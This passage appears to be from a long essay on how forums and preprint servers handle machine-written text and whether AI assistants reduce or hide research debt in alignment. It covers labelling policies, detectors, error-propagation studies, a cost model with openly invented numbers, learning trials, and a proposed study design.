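The moderators took much of their reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. People can't check most of what they read, so they rely on the writer. This works because writers stake some of their reputation on what they assert. Readers remember who has been right about which subjects, ask follow-up questions, and see how the writer's view changes.

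Readers can also trace a claim to its source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David judges that people should shun Alice, because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on what Eve told them, David has one witness instead of two. The three posts about debate have the same problem, which is harder to spot in machine-written text because such text often doesn't show where a claim came from.

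TsviBT argues in an essay that nobody holds the beliefs a language model's text expresses, so there is nobody to question about them. TsviBT calls such text "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses", which readers can mistake for what a community thinks. In TsviBT's view, people shouldn't post machine-written text containing surprising claims they haven't investigated, and if they have investigated, they know enough to write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. TsviBT accepts that the objection gets weaker the more a person changes the text.

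Some commenters thought the argument was too broad. One gave the example of a future model that writes a computer-checked proof and explains it in ordinary language. Readers would care whether the explanation was right, and hardly at all about anyone's state of mind. Another pointed out that most serious users go back and forth with a model over several drafts, so their text is a mix of human and machine writing. The argument is therefore strongest for conceptual posts, whose readers want to know which objections the author considered and how confident the author is.

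The moderators rely on a narrower claim, that a model's text isn't the testimony of the person who publishes it. They take no position on whether it can be testimony at all. They worry mainly about an author who can't explain why a sentence sounds so confident, because a model changed the wording and the author didn't notice. This is realistic, since models asked to revise research papers have added qualifications that the original text didn't support.

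### Neel Nanda's objection

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected to the 2026 policy in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. By his reading of the rules, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as machine output, and he expected readers to treat the label as a reason to skip the text. He would have either broken the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested letting authors tag posts by how much a model had helped, or state that they stood by a post as much as if they had written every word.

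Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he doesn't trust people to make this judgment about their own posts, because he had seen even experienced users get it wrong too often. But he considered dictation a different case. None of Nanda's posts looked machine-written to him, and they scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Nanda said he would be reasonably happy if the policy counted dictated text as human-written, and Habryka agreed that seemed reasonable.

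This solved Nanda's problem but left the rule unclear. The written rule depends on how an author produced the text, but enforcement seems to depend on the detector's score and whether the moderators think the text looks machine-written. A new user who works exactly as Nanda does, but whose posts score higher, can't expect the same outcome.

Another commenter's experience gave some support to Habryka's doubts about authors' judgment. The commenter was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, which they dictated and Claude cleaned up. They noticed no loss of quality at first, but on rereading they found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" and started rewriting everything by hand, though they mostly blamed their own dictation for leaving too much out.

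In a later LessWrong post, a critic argued that the policy was worse than it looked. The critic called the rules vague and hard to enforce, and predicted that honest people would stop using models while others kept using them without labels. A moderator replied that the new policy permits almost everything the old one did, and more, because there is now a place for machine-written text. The critic preferred to measure effort directly, for example by tracking how long someone spends editing a draft. But after a long discussion, the critic conceded part of the case for the policy, which is that good writing used to be a rough sign of careful thinking and stops being one when a model can polish anything.

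Another critic worried that researchers who got good results from automated alignment research would also have to persuade people to read them despite the label. A moderator replied in early 2026 that models couldn't yet do such research at a reasonable cost, and that the big laboratories would probably manage it first. Anthropic's agents have since found training methods that reduce measurable alignment failures, so the moderator's prediction about laboratories has held up better than his or her doubt about the models.

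### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum sought a compromise between banning machine-written text and leaving everything to readers' votes. Authors had to disclose such text at the top of a post, and moderators made poor posts less visible. For example, if someone had a model expand a list of bullet points, published the result unedited, and the post was bad, moderators would move it from the front page to the author's personal blog. Well-made posts written with a model were welcome.

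Disclosure by authors didn't work well. People who had used a model only for research added notices they didn't need, while some low-effort posts began with a claim that the author had edited them substantially. Since July 2026 the forum has assigned the labels itself, using Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education also used. Depending on its score, a post goes unlabeled or is labeled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine-written text get no label.

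Authors can dispute a label, and they can see it before posting by saving a draft. This helps people whose writing was mislabeled, but the preview also lets anyone reword a post until the label disappears.

One commenter thought that labeling machine-written wording missed the more serious problem of authors adopting a model's faulty reasoning. An author who restates that reasoning in their own words gets no label, while someone who has carefully checked a machine-written draft gets one. LessWrong's policy has the same gap. Its moderators had featured a post on solar storms whose author used language models for research. A reader later reported that an expert had found the plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post then said it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought the core argument was fine and most complaints about the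 use of models were beside the point. The discussion did not establish which errors, if any, came from a model.

### What the preprint servers decided

arXiv has restricted whole types of paper. Since October 2025, according to its announcement *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. 404 Media quotes arXiv as receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

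The restriction also applies to reviews that people write themselves. This is a particular problem for alignment, because many of its arguments would count as position papers and the field has no central journal to review them. Some authors will probably post on forums instead, so a tool that searches only arXiv will miss more of the field's arguments and surveys.

arXiv's penalties for unchecked machine output came in May 2026. As FlowingData (2026) reports, authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a model wrote, such as invented references or a leftover comment from the model. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. CERN Courier (2026) describes the second requirement as applying in some cases, and typically ending after three papers.

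Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban also catches only careless authors, because someone who deletes the model's comments and checks that every reference exists can still submit a machine-written argument that is wrong.

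SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers on AI for about three months from November 2025 while it worked on new rules. Its *AI Policy* (2026) allows authors to use models for translation, copy-editing and supervised literature searches if they disclose it, but not to include generated text word for word. It also rejects overviews that contribute nothing to scholarship, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Cohen, the server's director, says the moderators will rely on their own judgment and won't enter a "technological arms race". They expect models to learn the rules from training data and then produce papers that follow them exactly.

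### What a corpus builder can do with labels and detectors

LessWrong's blocks for machine-written text are the most useful labels for anyone collecting alignment texts. The page's HTML marks each block and includes the model's name, so a program can remove the block or record its source. But one reader complained that the blocks look like ordinary text in a feed reader, and converting posts to plain text could also erase the boundaries. The corpus builder has to extract the labels before converting the posts and store them separately.

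The EA Forum's labels apply to whole posts, so they don't show which paragraphs a model wrote. Neither forum's current labels cover older posts. arXiv's penalties keep some papers out but don't identify which accepted papers contain machine-written text.

For everything else, a corpus builder has to use a detector, and detectors soon become outdated. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator commented that machine-written submissions had become much harder to recognize within a month or two. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long because models change and users adapt.

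Detectors can also be unfair to some writers. *A Letter to the Editor*, a LessWrong post, reports that detectors often flag its author's prose, and blames the formal structure and frequent dashes. If a corpus builder deletes every flagged post, such writers may disappear from the collection, along with people who used a model to translate their own work. Keeping the posts and storing their detector scores would be better. Someone training a model could then exclude high-scoring posts, while someone looking for objections to debate could include them.

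A cutoff date excludes machine-written text more reliably than any detector. The first version of the Alignment Research Dataset ended in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, so it should contain very little undisclosed machine-written text. It is too old for most searches, but it is a good baseline for studying what has changed since.

### Do errors really go around the loop?

The best-documented case comes from medicine. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania in early 2024. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it, naming joke funders and stating in at least one preprint that the entire paper was made up. By April, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their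 symptoms matched it. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers later cited the preprints in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which retracted the paper.

A false claim on a preprint server can therefore reach both chatbots and a peer-reviewed journal. This case doesn't demonstrate the complete loop, though, because people invented the claim on purpose and neither account establishes that the three researchers found the preprints through a chatbot.

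Errors also spread by copying, even without language models. *CheckIfExist* (2026) cites work from 2008 on "citation mutation", in which mistakes in highly cited papers reappear across the literature. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* warns that fabricated references can start similar chains of false attribution, which are hard to undo.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated the whole loop, though not with alignment texts. In the most realistic version of the experiment, a model answered each question ten times using passages from real web pages. The researchers had it expand one answer into an article, added the article to the pages, searched them again and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. They called the answers collapsed when all ten named the same items or, for questions without a list of items, when the two answers in every pair they compared were paraphrases of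 each other. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the answers had collapsed at the start for 2 percent of questions that compare things, such as the best restaurants in a city, and for 77 percent at the end. Without the added articles, the answers didn't collapse.

This is mainly a loss of variety, but the content changed too. In a harsher version that replaced every source in each round, *Half-Life* went from appearing in all ten answers about the best video games to none. The simulations probably exaggerate the effect on a forum, because each new article answered the same question and no new human writing was added.

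Druck and Smith also ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions. In June 2026 it classified 42.7 percent as at least partly AI-generated, up from 38.9 percent in January. Most of the questions compared products, places or people, and such topics attract a lot of marketing. The share could be much lower for questions about alignment, for which there is no comparable count.

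Machine-written sources don't necessarily make answers worse. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model wrote 20 articles for each of 1,000 questions, and the researchers added them one by one to ten ordinary web pages. When two thirds of the pages were machine-written, about 80 percent of the top ten search results were too, but the share of correct answers stayed between 68 and 71 percent throughout. The new articles were correct more often than the original pages (67 percent against 52), probably because each article combined several of those pages.

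The team then repeated the test with articles that contained deliberate errors. With a standard keyword search, these articles made up 19 percent of the top results, but accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 percent because the model writing the answers almost never cited them. When a language model ranked the results, almost none of these articles appeared there. The test used short factual questions with known answers, though, and a missing caveat about debate is much harder to detect than a wrong name or number. The accurate articles also drew directly on the original web pages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each new article draws on earlier machine-written ones.

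## Do these tools reduce research debt or hide it?

Many explanations that models write never become part of the literature because they stay in one person's chat window. A newcomer who asks Claude about a post on infra-Bayesianism may understand it an hour later, but the post is still as hard to read as before.

People disagree about whether private explanations reduce research debt partly because they count different things as debt. If debt is the hours readers spend, private explanations can reduce it. But *Research Debt* also counts the lack of a publicly digested version of an idea, which private explanations don't address.

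### The case that they reduce it

A written explanation has to suit all its readers at once, but an assistant can explain the same idea differently to a lawyer and a physicist, and answer their follow-up questions. It can also find related work and translate between vocabularies, so a reader doesn't have to learn an author's private terms just to find out whether a post is useful.

Olah and Carter rejected the idea of having one person write a textbook because nobody has the energy to polish every idea from scratch. An assistant doesn't have this limit. Olah and Carter also wrote in 2017 that almost no one was working as a distiller. If that is still roughly true of alignment, most posts will never get a good human-written explanation, and the realistic alternative to an assistant is struggling with the original.

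*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied people's ordinary web browsing and found that language model use was associated with greater individual exploration. This is only a correlation, and curious people may use the models more.

### The case that they hide it

When a post skips a step in its argument, a confused reader can ask about it in the comments, where everyone who arrives later can read the author's reply. If readers ask an assistant instead, each gets a private answer, and the author may never learn that the step is missing.

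Authors may also put in less effort. Someone who expects readers to paste a post into ChatGPT has less reason to spend an extra hour making it clear. Anyone considering writing a distillation can expect fewer readers. If assistants make bad writing bearable, fewer people will complain about it.

Writing an explanation also helps its author. *Research Debt* says that trouble explaining an idea is often a sign that people don't understand it as well as they could. An author who has a model turn rough notes into clear prose may miss this sign. Readers may miss it too, because fluent text can make them feel that they understand the idea, which is close to the illusion that Messeri and Crockett warned about.

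### Which kinds of debt can a tool pay off?

Language models handle poor exposition better than any other kind of research debt. The idea is sound and already published, so a model can rewrite the explanation, add an example or define the terms. This works less well when the post leaves out a step, because the model then has to find it elsewhere or make one up. Other readers benefit only if someone checks the new explanation and publishes it.

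A summary of an undigested idea may even do harm by making the idea look finished. A researcher could use a model to work out a better version, especially if the idea is mathematical, and publishing the result would reduce research debt. But working out a better version is research, which a tool that only searches and summarizes can't do.

The argument that these tools hide research debt is strongest for bad abstractions and notation, which assistants can make easier to live with. A physics student can ask a model to keep track of the signs in a problem about electric charge, but textbooks will still treat electrons as negative. Changing a convention takes agreement among many people, and they have less reason to change it if everyone has a model to translate for them. Translation can also blur real differences, as when two authors mean different things by "optimization".

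It is harder to judge whether these tools reduce noise. A search tool can find the ten relevant posts among a thousand, and a model can supply the one-sentence summary that readers want. But LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy*, which quotes Olah and Carter, blames noise partly on incentives. Researchers are rewarded for being prolific, and the simplest way to reach interested readers is to get everyone's attention. Models also make it easier to publish more. Someone who screens 100 posts a month at three minutes each spends five hours. If a tool halves the time per post but the number of posts doubles, they still spend five hours.

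### A cost model with invented numbers

Suppose 500 people want to understand a difficult post, and each needs 6 hours with the original. That is 3,000 hours in total. If someone spends 60 hours writing a distillation that takes 2 hours to read, the total falls to

60 + 500 × 2 = 1,060 hours.

If each reader instead spends 1 hour with an assistant and 2 hours checking its explanation, the total is 1,500 hours. If nobody checks, the total drops to 500 hours, but readers believe the assistant's errors and pass them on.

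For *N* readers, the original takes 6*N* hours in total, the distillation 60 + 2*N*, the assistant with checking 3*N*, and the assistant without checking *N*. The distillation therefore takes less time than the original once there are more than 15 readers, and less than the checked assistant once there are more than 60. Readers could also use the assistant to explain the distillation. If that cuts checking to half an hour per reader, the total is 60 + 1.5*N* hours.

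| Option | 20 readers | 50 readers | 500 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 120 hours | 300 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Human distillation | 100 | 160 | 1,060 |
| Assistant with checking | 60 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Assistant without checking | 20 | 50 | 500 |
| Distillation plus assistant | 90 | 135 | 810 |

Many theoretical posts probably have fewer than 60 readers who would spend hours on them. An assistant saves those readers time even if they check its output carefully, and nobody loses much if a distillation is never written. A good human explanation is still worth writing for the ideas that every newcomer has to learn, and it also makes the assistant more useful.

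In the model, assistants could also discourage distillers. Without assistants, the distillation saves 500 readers a total of 1,940 hours, after subtracting the writing time. If they all have assistants and check the answers, it saves only 440. Each reader is right to use an assistant, because it saves them three hours compared with reading the original. But if the distiller decides that the smaller benefit isn't worth the effort, the group spends 440 hours more than it needed to.

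The 500-hour figure for skipping the check leaves out time lost to errors. If 15 percent of readers who don't check come away with a serious misunderstanding, and each misunderstanding later wastes 10 hours, that adds 750 hours, for a total of 1,250. This is more than the distillation takes but less than checking everything. If each misunderstanding wastes 20 hours, the total is 2,000. Assuming the check catches every error, it saves time overall when a misunderstanding wastes more than about 13 hours. Someone who is just curious can reasonably skip it, but someone about to spend a month on an experiment should check, because a misunderstanding could waste much of that month.

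Checking time matters just as much. If it falls below an hour, the checked assistant beats the distillation for an audience of any size. But checking one disputed position in a forum debate can take half an hour or more, so 2 hours is enough to check about four.

Readers could also share the checking. If one person spends 10 hours correcting an assistant's explanation and publishes it, and 500 others read it in an hour each, the total is 510 hours. The published explanation is a distillation with a machine-written first draft, so it would reduce public research debt as well as private. But this estimate assumes that 10 hours is enough for a job that took the human distiller 60, which is almost certainly false for an undigested idea.

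### Do people learn as much from an assistant?

The model assumes that everyone ends up with the same understanding, whichever option they choose. Several experiments have tested a similar assumption, but none used alignment texts.

Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 people to compare learning from a language model's summaries with learning through ordinary web search, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). The results support their theory that summaries lead to shallower knowledge even when the core facts are the same, because readers don't have to find and combine the sources themselves.

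In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that the raters found advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the writers got the same payment whatever the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to read beyond the summary.

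Newer trials have had mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a gain. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Renzella, 2026) both found a loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found losses in arithmetic and reading. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found lower grades in a whole university course.

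| Trial | Who took part | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Any AI tool plus the web, or the web alone | Test scores 0.28 SD higher at once and 0.21 SD higher after a week |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | Learning a programming library with or without an assistant | 50% against 67% on a quiz (0.74 SD lower) |
| Renzella | 55 programming students | ChatGPT or web search | 39% against 52% on a recall test after 48 hours |
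| Liu, Christian and colleagues | 168 adults (reading test) | Practice with or without an assistant | 76% against 89% of later questions right (0.42 SD lower) |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | Course sections with or without an AI tutor | Final grades 0.37 SD lower within the same course |

SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. A gain of 0.28 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

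Contractor and Reyes gave all their students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. The students then took a test without help, and an unexpected second test a week later. Those with AI access scored higher on both, but the gain on the second test could be chance (p = 0.068). Part of the gain on the first may come from cheating, since more students with AI access broke the rules on that test. Without those who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, though many of those experiments used specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots.

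The way people used the assistant probably explains much of the disagreement. In the essay experiment, 61 percent of the students who used ChatGPT worked only with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9 percent used it only to do the work for them. The second group was only about six people. Their essays at first scored 1.5 SD higher than those of students without AI, but 0.14 SD lower a week later.

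Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, encouraged their engineers to work as fast as possible. According to Anthropic, which published the study, the four people who left everything to the assistant averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent and took about two and a half minutes longer. In the second arithmetic experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of problems without help, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints and 77 percent for those who had no AI.

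These people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been different to begin with. Some trials avoid this problem by assigning the method. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted GPT-4 improved their results in math practice by 48 percent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 percent. Students whose version gave hints and withheld answers scored higher on the exam than those with the unrestricted one, by 0.18 SD according to Contractor and Reyes. They list six experiments that steered people toward using the same AI tool as a tutor, and later scores rose in four.

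Asking a literature tool for a summary and stopping there is like asking for the answer, while reading the post and asking about a confusing step is like asking for a hint. If the results carry over, newcomers will learn more by using an assistant alongside the post, though this takes longer than the single hour in the cost model.

The evidence that fluent text gives people a false sense of understanding is weaker. In the essay experiment, students with AI access rated their own knowledge no higher than the others, even though they scored better on the test. Students without access overestimated the benefit of AI, guessing that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points. The actual gain was 3.9 points, and students who had used AI guessed 3.0.

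These numbers may not apply to alignment. Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March, and still warns against generalizing their findings even across American schools. Unlike K-12 students, most newcomers to alignment are adults who chose the subject, and many of their questions have no known answer.

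Even if some newcomers learn too little from an assistant, it may still save time overall. Suppose one in five of the 500 readers later discovers that they didn't understand the idea and has to spend 6 hours on the original. The total time with the checked assistant rises from 1,500 to 2,100 hours, which is about twice the total for the distillation but still well below 3,000. It reaches 3,000 only if half the readers have to go back to the original.

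### Where the saved time goes

The best recent figures on time saved come from science in general. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. Seven hours is the average among those who reported a net saving (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026), so the average for all scientists is probably lower.

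Checking uses up part of the time saved. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. In the cost model, the assistant saves each reader 5 hours and checking takes 2 of them, or 40 percent, which is high but not unrealistic.

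Many scientists check less, at least in the chat itself. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests, though more often when a request needed more expertise. They may also have checked answers by opening the papers, which wouldn't appear in the messages.

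Saving time on one stage of research also moves work to the next. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments. A growing backlog could mean that scientists have more good ideas or just more ideas. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, but that many seemed worth considering.

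In alignment, such a backlog would be research debt, because it would consist of posts whose conceptual ideas no expert has had time to judge. If assistants help people produce these posts faster than experts can work through them, the debt grows even as each post becomes easier to read.

The survey has clear limits. Most of its lead researchers work for Google, which sells AI tools, and the scientists came from online panels that may include too many heavy users. People are also bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study of experienced programmers who believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Models have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

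### A trial on newcomers to alignment

To tell whether these tools reduce research debt or hide it, a trial would have to measure both what people learn and what they leave behind for the next reader. The experiments so far measure only learning. *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (Downes, 2026) describes one by Ennion and McLellan, which gave students aged 16 to 18 difficult math questions and either a human tutor, an AI tutor or internet search. This design could compare AI tutoring with both human tutoring and no tutoring.

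An alignment course could do something similar with three topics:

1. Experts choose one topic with a poor explanation, one scattered over many posts and one that nobody has digested well. They write a distillation of each and record how long it takes.
2. The organizers divide 120 newcomers into 12 groups of ten. Each group studies one topic from the original texts with ordinary search, one with an assistant as well, and one from the distillation. The combinations rotate between groups.
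3. Each group has a shared page for each topic, where people can post notes, questions and corrections if they want to.
4. Everyone takes a test without help at the end and an unannounced one a month later. They also predict their own scores.
5. Another 120 newcomers study the same topics from whatever is now public, meaning the original texts, the notes and, where there is one, the distillation. Half of them can also use an assistant.

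The tests should ask for an argument's assumptions, the strongest objection to it and who holds which view, since summaries tend to lose these. They should also include a case that none of the texts discuss. Experts would grade the answers without knowing how each person had studied.

The trial can be fairly small because each person tries all three methods. If people's scores on different topics correlate at 0.5, about 100 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between two methods. The separate groups matter for the later newcomers because a single excellent note could decide the result if everyone shared one page per method.

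If these tools reduce research debt, people should learn about as much with an assistant as from a distillation, and still know it a month later. Good public explanations should also make little difference to later newcomers who have their own assistant. If the tools hide the debt, people who use them should be confident but score lower after a month, shared pages should be nearly empty, and later newcomers should need as many hours as the first ones did.

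The result could easily be mixed. People might learn well from the assistant but post nothing, so the tools would save each reader time without reducing public research debt. They might also do well on the poorly explained topic and badly on the undigested one. With only one topic of each kind, that difference would be suggestive rather than conclusive, but it would help the field decide where human distillers should spend their 60 hours.

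Assistants could take years to discourage experts from writing explanations, so a short trial can't show whether they do. Someone could instead track the share of alignment posts each year that explain other people's work, and compare topics that assistants explain well with topics they explain badly. If assistants are discouraging people from writing explanations, that share should fall mainly for the topics that assistants explain well.
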